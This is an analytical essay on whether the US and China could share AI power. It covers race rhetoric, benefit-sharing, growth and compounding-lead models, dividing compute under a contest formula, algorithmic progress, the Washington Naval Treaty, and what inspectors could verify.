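If talk of a race constrains leaders, they should find it hard to compromise in public. Two US-China summits in late 2026 provide a limited test of this.

After the September summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen and said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Catherine Thorbecke describes both statements in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

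US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

Talk of a race did not stop the two governments from discussing limits on AI, but neither leader is reported to have accepted a cap on his country's AI capabilities or a division of computing power. The new phrases are about safety and leave open who should lead, so Trump could call for guardrails without giving up the goal of winning. A written agreement to keep the two countries level would be a much harder test of whether past rhetoric limits what a leader can accept.

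### Whether the rhetoric describes real stakes

Defenders of race language can reply that it is accurate. If a small lead in AI would let one country disarm the other, as Aschenbrenner argues, a leader who says the country must win is giving a fair warning, and milder words would not make the advantage easier to share. Under either explanation, leaders would talk about winning and refuse to divide power, so their speeches alone cannot show which is right.

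The timing of policy changes could help show whether rhetoric or the stakes cause positions to harden. If rhetoric is the cause, positions should harden after leaders commit themselves in public, even when the technology has barely changed. If the stakes are the cause, positions should follow changes in what AI can do. Amodei's change of emphasis fits either explanation, because between 2017 and 2024 race talk became more common, AI improved enormously and Chinese developers became stronger competitors.

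Private records would be more revealing. Officials who promise victory in speeches but discuss parity in private probably do not believe that the prize is indivisible. Yeltsin's description of a unanimous Security Council suggests that Russia's leaders sincerely feared a precedent in Chechnya, although he was also defending his decision to go to war. People may come to believe what they often say in public, so even sincere private statements would not prove that rhetoric had no effect.

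Experiments can vary the wording while keeping the facts the same. In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They randomly assigned respondents to read a nationalist argument for American leadership in AI, a warning about the risks of an arms race, an appeal to common humanity, or no argument. Respondents then rated two proposals, one to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China and the other to cooperate with China to avoid an arms race.

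The messages had little effect, except that the arms race warning reduced support for military investment. Many respondents did not see investment and cooperation as alternatives. This is some evidence that a nationalist message does not by itself turn voters against compromise. But reading one short argument in 2018 is very different from hearing leaders talk about a race for years, and the survey asked about cooperation in general rather than an equal division of power.

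The clearest evidence would come from a serious offer of parity that both sides could verify. If a government rejected the offer when its rival called it "parity" but accepted the same terms as a "victory for American security" or a "win for China's development", the wording would have been the obstacle. If it rejected the terms whatever they were called, the cause would more likely be the technology, distrust of its rival or a wish to dominate.

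## Whether shared AI wealth can be turned into military power

Many of the writers who think rivals could not share AI supremacy still think they could share the income from AI. But if the state receiving the income can quickly turn it into weapons, a rival that shares income also shares power, and has the same reasons to refuse. If the recipient cannot do this, the rival can share the income safely, but the money will do little to protect the recipient.

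In the earlier example, war is worth 0.48 of the prize to A and 0.32 to B. Suppose A agrees to give B half of the income. If B buys weapons that raise its chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.6, war becomes worth 0.48 to B and 0.32 to A, so A loses bargaining power as well as the money. If the money buys no useful weapons, war is still worth only 0.32 to B, and A can cut B's share from 0.5 to just over 0.32 without giving B a reason to fight.

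### How a large payment becomes power sharing

Whether a payment of money changes the balance of power depends on the amount and the terms. Such a payment looks like benefit sharing rather than power sharing because it seems to leave that balance unchanged.

Suppose a country has an income of 100 a year and spends 2 of it on its armed forces. An extra 0.1 a year would hardly matter, but an extra 20 could raise its military budget from 2 to 22. Restricting the money to hospitals would not prevent this, because the country could move its own hospital budget to the army. If the giver sees the other side arming, it can stop paying unless it has made an irrevocable promise. Very large, irrevocable payments therefore come close to power sharing.

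After the Second World War, the United States helped pay to rebuild Western Europe under the Marshall Plan. It wanted those countries as allies, so it had little reason to mind if the aid let them afford bigger armies. A payment to a rival is harder to justify because the rival could use the money to strengthen its military.

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, which summarises a report from the research organisation GovAI, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish between sharing the resources needed to develop AI, access to finished systems, and financial proceeds. Sharing resources would do most for a country that wants its own AI industry, but could also spread dangerous technology. Proceeds let the receiver choose what to buy, but may not give it any say in how AI develops. Some arrangements would also make the receiver dependent on the supplier, which the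 supplier might count as an advantage. Suppliers therefore often worry about the features of a transfer that receivers most want.

Clare and colleagues add that sharing AI wealth could make a race less intense by leaving the loser better off, as it does in RAND's race model. But a government that mainly fears domination will still race unless its share of the wealth also makes it safer.

### When a rival's larger gain matters

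Political scientists have long disagreed about whether a state should accept a profitable deal if its rival would profit more. Liberal institutionalists assume that states care mainly about their own gains, or absolute gains. Realists such as Joseph Grieco reply that states also care about relative gains, because a rival that gains more may later use the difference against them.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that the two schools need not assume that states want different things. How much a state worries about relative gains depends on the constraints it faces, especially whether a richer rival could profit by using force. According to an essay on the website E-IR, this implies that cooperation has poor prospects when states would lose little by fighting, and becomes feasible when they would lose enough to be deterred.

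Suppose two states each have an income of 100, and a deal would raise A's income to 110 and B's to 130. The richer state would have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war, and the winner would take whatever income the war had not destroyed.

| Share of income that war destroys | What B could expect from war after the deal | B's income if it keeps the peace | Should A accept the deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
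| 10 per cent | 173 | 130 | No |
| 50 per cent | 96 | 130 | Yes |

If war destroys 10 per cent, B could use the threat of war to demand at least 173 of the combined 240. A would be left with at most 67, less than the 100 it had before the deal. If war destroys half, B has no reason to fight and A keeps its extra 10. A wants the same thing in both cases, but it would accept the deal only if war would destroy more than about a third of the total.

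A blog post for political science students, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), draws on Powell to criticise the usual liberal argument, which relies on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Players in that game benefit from cooperating because they will meet again. If one player can eliminate the other after the first round, there may be no later rounds in which restraint is rewarded. The post also argues that gains from bargaining are always relative, since a larger share for one side means a smaller share for the other. That is true of a fixed prize, but cooperation on AI could increase the total income to be divided.

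Duncan Snidal argued that relative gains generally matter less when there are more states. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realists' argument, and that Powell's model left out other reasons to care about relative gains. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, also disputes Snidal's result, arguing that it rests on two inaccurate assumptions. Even if the result holds, it would do little to reduce concern about relative gains in AI, because the United States and China are so far ahead of all other states.

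If Fearon is right that wealth gives little military advantage over a nuclear state, two nuclear powers need not worry much about each other's income. But an agreement to share AI income might have to last for decades. If AI made a disarming strike cheap during that time, a difference in wealth that was harmless when the states signed would become dangerous.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

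A country might also become dominant through economic growth alone. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson gives two arguments for this, one about faster growth and one about unclaimed resources, though he calls his conclusions tentative.

When economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. If the American economy is eight times as large as Britain's and both double every 30 years, it will still be eight times as large in a century. Davidson argues that AGI could change this by letting countries use their output to build AI systems and robots, whose labour would produce more output. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones.

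In the simplest version of Davidson's model, which leaves out trade and copying, an economy that starts with output Y0 reaches Y0/(1 − kY0t) after time t, where k sets how fast it grows. If the leader starts at 1.5 and the follower at 1, the leader has reached 6 when the follower reaches 2, and 15 when the follower reaches 2.5. The formula soon gives infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period.

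Davidson also expresses the lead in years. At 3 per cent growth, an economy 50 per cent larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead. If growth sped up until output doubled every two years, a 14-year lead would amount to seven doublings, making the leader's economy 128 times as large as its rival's. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

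Trade makes it harder for a country to outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the other three quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

Davidson thinks the leader in AI could reach that level, and points out that Britain's share of world output rose from 1 to 8 per cent between 1500 and 1900. Eightfold growth relative to the rest of the world would give the United States about 70 per cent of world output, or China about two thirds. But Britain's rise took four centuries and still left it with less than a tenth of the total, so it is weak evidence that a country could reach a majority. A coalition would have less far to go, since by Forethought's figures the United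 States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce just over half.

No country can make everything it needs. Without the Dutch company ASML, for example, the United States would have to rediscover how to build the machines that make advanced chips. In one of Davidson's examples, ending trade cuts every country's output to a third. If output then doubled every year, the leading country would recover in less than two years, so it might accept the loss. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

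Davidson also argues that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by taking unclaimed resources, such as most of the Sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. If countries claimed resources in space in proportion to their economies, a country with 60 per cent of world output would get about 60 per cent of them. It would get a larger share only if the first country to arrive could take nearly everything, which Davidson leaves open.

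If growth works as Davidson suggests, the timing of a transfer matters as much as its size. In the example where the leader starts at 1.5 and the follower at 1, transferring a sixth of the leader's productive capital at the start would make the two equal, and they would stay equal. Once the leader had reached 15 and the follower 2.5, equality would require about 42 per cent of the leader's capital. A leader that wanted to stay ahead would therefore have most reason to refuse to transfer capital early, although it might willingly send consumer goods.

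### How fast technology leaks

Davidson's main doubt is whether a leader could stop others from copying its technology. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for long periods in the twentieth century, partly by adopting technology that already existed. OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, helped other developers reproduce the method.

Companies in the leading country would also want to sell abroad. American AI systems might show German workers how to build advanced robots, which would put much of the new machinery in Germany. The United States could ban such sales, but its companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors. Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. The most likely version is an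 American-led bloc that extends today's controls on chip exports to authoritarian countries.

Critics reply that copying might be too slow to matter. If engineers need a year to take a new product apart and learn how to make it, their copy is a year out of date. If the leader's technology is advancing a hundred times faster than today, that year is equivalent to a century of progress at today's pace. Spying would also become harder if AI systems replaced most of the researchers whom foreign agents now try to recruit.

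A defender of Davidson can answer that the followers' engineers would have AI too, and that AI should speed up copying as well as invention. Whether this reply is right depends on how good the followers' AI is while the leader is pulling away. If it is only slightly behind the leader's, they might copy a product in weeks, but otherwise they could be rich and still fall behind. Access to advanced AI may therefore be worth more to a state trying to keep up than a large cash payment.

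Some suppliers would be in a stronger position. ASML could demand a large share of the profits from the leader, or wait a few months and work with the second-best AI developer instead. The leader would find it harder to cut off this income than a gift.

### RAND's model of a lead that compounds

Tobias Sytsma's RAND study, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, tests similar ideas in a model of two economic blocs, a leader and a follower. The income gap between them depends on differences in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have to run it, as well as on how much other capital each has built up.

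Each gap has its own growth rate, written λx for quality, λz for use and λh for hardware. A negative rate means that copying and investment by the follower tend to close the gap. Three other numbers measure the feedback between gaps: β is how much wider use improves the AI, ρ is how much better AI widens its use, and μ is how much extra income goes into hardware. A temporary lead can then grow in several ways:

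- In an intelligence explosion, better AI speeds up AI research so much that the quality gap widens by itself (λx is above zero).
- In a development flywheel, use improves the AI and better AI increases use, faster than copying can close the gaps (βρ > λxλz).
- In a hardware moat, the leader spends its extra income on hardware and learns from running more AI (βμ > λx(λh + μ)).

For example, suppose the gaps in quality and use would each close at a rate of 0.2 a year without feedback between them, so λxλz is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.9, their product is 0.81 and the lead grows. If they are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead disappears. These conditions for the flywheel apply only while the leader has enough hardware.

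Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with different values for these numbers. In 39 to 62 per cent of them, the leader became at least a hundred times as rich as the follower within 20 years, depending on how long its head start lasted and how quickly investment responded. In about a fifth, the lead faded. In the rest it was growing, but so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

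These percentages depend on the values Sytsma chose to test, so they are not probabilities. The growth rate of the quality gap, λx, ranged evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five eighths of the simulations assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. These simulations produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps, so roughly 78 per cent of them reached a hundredfold gap, compared with between 5 and 6 per cent of those without an intelligence explosion. Sytsma's results therefore support Davidson's view that much depends on whether copying can keep up.

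In the model, a payment's effect on power also appears to depend on why the follower is falling behind. If the leader's income is 100 and the follower's is 1, giving the follower 20 per cent of the leader's income leaves them with 80 and 21, which shrinks the gap from a hundredfold to less than fourfold. With a hardware moat, the follower is falling behind because it can't afford enough hardware, so the money would directly address the problem. In an intelligence explosion, it is falling behind because its AI is worse, so money would help only if it could buy better AI.

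Sytsma simulated attempts by the follower to slow the leader's research and hardware growth once the leader was five times as rich, but did not simulate payments. The strongest of these attempts prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 per cent of those with one. The follower would also have less time in an explosion. Sytsma's summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* gives a median of about 10 years to reach a hundredfold gap with an explosion and 14.5 years without one.

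Sytsma leaves open whether the richer bloc could turn its economic dominance into military dominance over the poorer one, which would depend partly on deterrence. The model omits alliances and assumes that AI can completely replace human labour and that its owners can control it.

### Which transfers could become weapons

The leader in AI could share its gains with a rival by sending cash or goods, giving it shares in AI companies, or letting it use advanced models. Nobody has measured how quickly each of these could add to military strength, so the order below, from least to most convertible, is a rough judgement.

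| What the giver shares | How it could add to military strength | Likely delay | Whether the giver can stop or reverse it | What the giver can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Healthier people; savings for the health budget | Years | Can stop deliveries | Shipments, but not what the savings buy |
| Consumer goods | Savings elsewhere; some civilian products have military uses | Months to years | Can stop deliveries | Shipments, but not every use |
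| Shares in AI companies | Dividends and sales provide cash | Months to years | Can freeze them if the companies are under its laws | Ownership and payments |
| Cash | Buys any weapons, skills or machines that someone will sell | Months to years | Can stop future payments only | Payments, but little of the spending |
| Use of models on the giver's servers | Help with weapons design, planning and hacking | Days to years | Can end access at once, but not erase what the receiver has learned | Requests, but not always their purpose |
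| Factories | Produce weapons after retooling | Months to years | Difficult without force | Buildings, but not everything they make |
| Chips | Train and run military AI | Weeks to months | Difficult after delivery | Large data centres, but not the work inside |
| General-purpose robots | Build weapons and more robots, or fight | Days to months | Possible if the giver controls their software | Very little once they are dispersed |

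The terms of a transfer can move it up or down this list. A leader could offer an older model, or one built only for medicine, and limit how fast it runs. Access to the leader's best general model would be much closer to power sharing, especially if the receiver could train its own model on the answers. Robots that the leader could switch off remotely would be less dangerous to the leader than robots the receiver could reprogram.

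The giver's safeguards also make the transfer less valuable to the receiver. Shares in a foreign company are of little use in a crisis if the foreign government can freeze them, as Western governments froze Russia's foreign reserves in 2022. A hospital or factory that depends on a rival's AI could stop working the day the rival withdrew access. A state that accepted many such transfers could become much richer but also easier to coerce.

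### Buying weapons from the rival

Suppose A earns 1,000 a year from AI and pays 20 per cent of it, or 200, to B. B spends half of this on weapons, but only A can make the most advanced ones, and A charges five times what they cost to produce. B's 100 then buys equipment that cost 20 to make, and the other 80 returns to A as profit. If A spends 100 on its own forces at cost, it gets five times as much equipment as B.

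A could also refuse to sell its best weapons, or keep control of the software and spare parts for the ones it sold. It would know the weaknesses of everything it sold and could try to disable B's equipment in a war. A fifth of A's AI income would therefore buy B far less than a fifth of the military strength that A could buy with all of it.

Another supplier would help B. If it charged twice the cost of production for equally good weapons, B's 100 would buy equipment worth 50. B could also build its own arms industry. Suppose spending 100 at home produces equipment worth only 10 in the first year, but the amount doubles every two years as B's engineers learn. After two years, B would get as much for its 100 at home as from A, and after six years it would get four times as much. But A would probably see the factories being built and could stop paying B before they were much use. A's own weapons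 would also have improved in the meantime.

B may not need A's newest weapons. If it already has nuclear weapons, it can build more missiles and submarines with technology it has had for decades. If Fearon is right that a secure deterrent prevents conquest, B could use part of its 200 to protect itself without A's permission. But if AI made submarines easy to find, B would need new ways to hide them, and it might be able to buy these only from A, the country searching for its submarines.

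## Whether a share of computing power is a share of strategic power

A state may prefer chips to cash if it doubts that its rival will keep paying, because it can use chips to build its own AI. Chips are also easier to count than most sources of power, so if the United States and China ever agreed to stay level in AI, they might well start by dividing compute. But the agreement would do little to keep them level if a state with half of the chips could still fall far behind, or if a state with slightly more than half could dominate the other.

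### Why compute looks like the natural unit

Developers can make AI more capable by using more compute or by finding more efficient algorithms. Spies can copy algorithms and rivals can discover them independently, but very few companies can make the chips that provide compute. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, and TSMC manufactures most of them with machines from ASML. Governments could count the chips as they leave the factory. Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls control of computing resources a central lever in governing AI.

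Computing power is now divided very unequally. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where AI chips have gone since 2022. It estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent early in 2024. The companies that build the best models often rent their chips from these five. The figures below, in millions of H100-equivalents, come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which describes them as tentative. H100-equivalents express each chip's peak speed relative to that of Nvidia's H100.

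| Company | Compute at the end of 2025 | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7, mostly rented | Its own models |
| Anthropic | Probably over 1, mostly rented | Its own models |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7, mostly owned | Its own models |
| Google | About 5, owned | Probably less than half for Google DeepMind; the rest for cloud customers and other products |
| Meta | About 2.3, owned | Perhaps half for advanced AI; the rest for choosing posts and advertisements |
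| Whole world | About 20 sold, of which 12 to 16 were running | |

A treaty would have to specify whether it counted chips by location, owner or user. American companies have data centres abroad, and US export rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent compute outside China. Users can also change quickly, without any chips being moved. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

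### The contest formula

Economists often model a contest by assuming that each side's chance of winning depends on its share of some resource. If one side has a share s of the compute, it wins with probability

s^m / (s^m + (1 − s)^m)

where m measures how sharply an edge decides the outcome. If m is 0, compute makes no difference. If m is 1, a side's chance of winning equals its share.

| Share of compute | Chance of winning at m = 1 | At m = 3 | At m = 10 |
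|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 51 per cent | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 55 per cent | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 60 per cent | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.98 |

An equal split of compute gives both sides the same chance of winning whatever m is, so a fair division is always possible in theory. But close to an equal split, each extra percentage point of compute adds about m percentage points to a side's chance of winning, so an error in counting compute that would hardly matter at m = 1 could decide the contest at m = 10.

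Powell's condition for preventive war shows how accurately inspectors would have to count compute. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a patient state attacks when it expects its rival's chance of winning to rise by more than 0.25. If the two start with equal compute, that happens when the rival's share is expected to reach 75 per cent at m = 1, 59 per cent at m = 3 and only 53 per cent at m = 10. If a limited attack would destroy only 2 per cent of the prize, a rise to 50.2 per cent would be enough at m = 10, and no inspector could guarantee a count that exact.

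Writers who think AI supremacy cannot be shared are implicitly assuming that m is large. Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons implies that compute would make little difference to whether one nuclear power could conquer another, although it might still matter a great deal in disputes over trade or influence. The value of m may therefore differ for each kind of dispute.

The formula also assumes that only the ratio matters, so 55 chips against 45 gives the same odds as 55 million against 45 million. If the outcome depended instead on how many more drones or automated scientists one side had, a fixed ratio of 55 to 45 would become more dangerous as both sides grew. An exactly equal split would avoid this problem.

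### What the evidence suggests about m

Nobody has fought a war with very advanced AI on both sides, so any value for m is a guess from indirect evidence. Some of that evidence suggests that a large advantage in compute brings only a modest advantage in capability. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that DeepSeek used 2.8 million hours of chip time for the final training run of its V3 model, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1. DeepSeek made up for having less compute with better algorithms.

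However, DeepSeek's most useful techniques work best at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. If real techniques behave like this, a state with fewer chips gains less from the same technique, even if its rival publishes it.

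Compute also affects how fast researchers find new algorithms, because they need chips to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling research compute alone would speed up progress by about 37 per cent.

This could turn a small inequality into a larger one. Suppose two states have equally good researchers but split research compute 55 to 45, and the smaller side makes its software six times as efficient every year. By Tadepalli's formula, the larger side's software improves about 9 per cent faster. If neither copied the other, after three years the larger side's combined advantage in chips and software would be about 67 to 33. At m = 3, its chance of winning would rise from 65 to 89 per cent, even though the division of chips had not changed.

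Recent experience at Anthropic somewhat supports the idea that research depends heavily on compute. The evaluation organisation METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that the true share is under half after accounting for the extra compute Anthropic would have given its researchers. That estimate relies on an assumption about how Anthropic responded to better AI tools.

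*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also links capability to compute. The length of the tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, and the supply of compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, if compute grows more slowly, task length grows proportionally more slowly. But the model rules out an explosion in capability driven by software alone, the possibility that would worry a state with equal chips and worse algorithms.

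The value of m probably depends on how well each side can keep its research secret. DeepSeek, for example, could build on published work and study its competitors' products. The example in which 55 to 45 becomes 67 to 33 assumes that neither side learns anything from the other. That assumption would become more realistic if governments took over AI development and closed it to outsiders.

### How better algorithms change the value of a chip

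*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders had generally assumed they needed more. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes the difference to rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

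In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues put models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale to compare old models with new ones. They found that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the yearly factor was between 16 and 60 from 2023 to 2025.

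If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a state with a secret lead of just under five months can do twice as much with each chip as its rival. At sixtyfold a year, a lead of about two months would be enough. With half of the chips, such a state would have two thirds of the effective compute. Its chance of winning would be 67 per cent at m = 1, 89 per cent at m = 3 and over 99.9 per cent at m = 10. Dividing the chips exactly in half would therefore do little to reassure its rival.

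These figures probably exaggerate how fast a leader could pull away. They measure how much the resources needed to match an already demonstrated capability fall over time, and a follower can save many of those resources by copying. Finding the next advance may be much harder. MIRI's higher range also depends on fitting a trend line to the most efficient models of each period.

### How long a lead lasts

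The lag between the best closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, shows roughly how long a company can keep a capability to itself. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier open-weight models were between 71 days (Llama 3.1) and 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) behind when they were released. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index.

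Open models are further behind the frontier on some tests that matter more for security. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for cyberattack and cyberdefence skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on tests with public ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, so general scores may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

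Even a lag of six or seven months is short, given that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. If chips were the only difference, and algorithms improved sixfold a year, China would need about 13 months to match each American advance, or less if its own stock of chips was growing. The lag may be shorter because China, with a tenth of the world's compute, can still concentrate enough of it on a few models, or because Chinese developers learn from American ones.

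This is evidence against a high m under present conditions. It is much weaker evidence about a secret race, because such comparisons leave out unreleased models. It also provides little evidence about how much AI each state can run. Two states with equally good models could still have very different numbers of automated programmers or weapons designers at work, and the number of chips affects this more directly than it affects model quality.

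### Chips that differ in quality and use

H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic speed, but a chip also needs fast memory and fast connections to other chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Two states with equal raw compute could therefore differ widely in how many AI agents they can run.

Chinese chips may be less useful in practice than their specifications suggest. Their software is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, so Chinese developers will probably prefer to train on Western chips for a few more years. Huawei's chips also lag in memory and speed. A division that gave China mainly Huawei chips and the United States mainly Nvidia ones would need an exchange rate between the two kinds of chip, and each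 side would argue for a rate that favoured it.

A state's strategic power also depends on how it uses its chips. Google and Meta use many of theirs for advertising or rent them to customers. If two states have 100 chips each, and one uses 40 for advanced AI while the other uses 20, the first has a two-to-one advantage for the moment. The second could catch up by taking chips from its companies. Because states could put commercial data centres to military use in a crisis, a treaty that counted only military chips would miss most of the compute available to them.

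Dividing existing chips would also fix each side's share only briefly. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. If two states began with equal stocks, and one tripled its stock while the other could buy no more, the second state's share would fall from 50 to 25 per cent in a year. A lasting division would have to cover new chips, and most of their supply depends on companies in the United States and allied countries.

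A change of export policy could move the balance just as fast in the other direction. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI estimates that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so the sale would more than double that stock. Huawei, by contrast, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

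### Thresholds that keep falling

If some dangerous capability needs a minimum amount of compute, a small lead near that threshold gives a large advantage, as if m had become very large. Two rivals could avoid this problem by both staying well below the threshold, as long as the threshold didn't move.

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability. If training a model with that capability takes 10^26 operations today and algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, it will take about 1.7 × 10^25 operations in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. Suppose a state hides 10,000 H100s, each doing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Training the model on them would take more than nine months today, but only about seven weeks a year from now.

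Kaplan's figures prompted an argument on LessWrong. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer backslashN (2026) thought they were very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Under one such proposal, Plan A, new algorithms would be published on the assumption that inspectors were watching every data centre large enough to exploit them. Vladimir Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need, and guessed that Anthropic's strongest models still took more than 10^26 operations. Nesov's reply suggests that monitoring would work for now, but the compute needed for those models will also fall.

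Anthropic now recommends that regulators start at 10^25 operations. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss some capable models, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A treaty could also lower its threshold, but it would then cover more and smaller data centres each year, making inspections more expensive and more intrusive.

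### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 the leading naval powers tried to fix the balance between them by counting ships. The Washington Naval Treaty set the ratio of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 5:5:3 for Britain, the United States and Japan, with smaller shares for France and Italy. It limited new capital ships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. The powers scrapped dozens of ships, some of them half built, and the three largest navies started almost no new battleships until the treaty expired.

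Japan's navy had wanted 70 per cent of the American total rather than 60. The difference was larger than it looks because many naval thinkers believed that a fleet's fighting strength rose with the square of its size, which corresponds roughly to m = 2. If so, Japan's chance against the whole American fleet was about 26 per cent with a 60 per cent ratio and 33 per cent with 70. Where the ships could fight affected the balance as much as how many there were. Japan accepted the lower ratio partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, and the United States also had to guard two oceans.

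The battleship limits largely held, and competition moved to other ships. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers, so navies built many of exactly that size. It did not limit the number of submarines or destroyers either. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed some of these gaps. Both treaties capped aircraft carriers, but not the quality of the aircraft and pilots on them, and in 1942 carriers decided the main battles of the Pacific war.

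Some countries cheated on tonnage, and several Japanese cruisers were well over the limit, but the treaty ended because Japan would no longer accept a smaller navy than Britain or the United States. By the mid-1930s Japan had invaded Manchuria and its navy wanted parity, which Britain and the United States refused. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. Within a year Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, the heaviest battleship in history.

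Computing power would be harder to divide than battleships. A battleship took years to build, had no commercial use and could serve for 20 years. The rate at which companies add AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, and most of that capacity has civilian uses.

Competition would also move to whatever the agreement left out, as naval competition moved to cruisers in the 1920s. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before developers train it further. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could lead developers to do more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from trial and error. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

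### What inspectors could check

Chips are easier to verify than algorithms, but outsiders can check some facts about chips much better than others.

| What a rival wants to know | How it could find out | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips exist | Factory and sales records | Output of factories closed to inspectors |
| Where they went | Customs records and serial numbers | Smuggled chips |
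| How large a data centre is | Satellite images, power use and cooling equipment | Small or disguised sites, and the exact mix of chips |
| Who uses the chips | Cloud companies' customer records | Users behind front companies |
| What the chips are doing | Inspectors or monitoring devices on site | Military work that looks like civilian work |
| How good the algorithms are | Access to researchers, code and unreleased models | Almost everything, without such access |

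Outsiders can learn a lot about a large data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with computing power equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 170 megawatts of power for its computers. Epoch AI worked this out from satellite images, the cooling equipment, company disclosures and the chips Huawei had available. It estimates that the site has about 7 per cent of the compute of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

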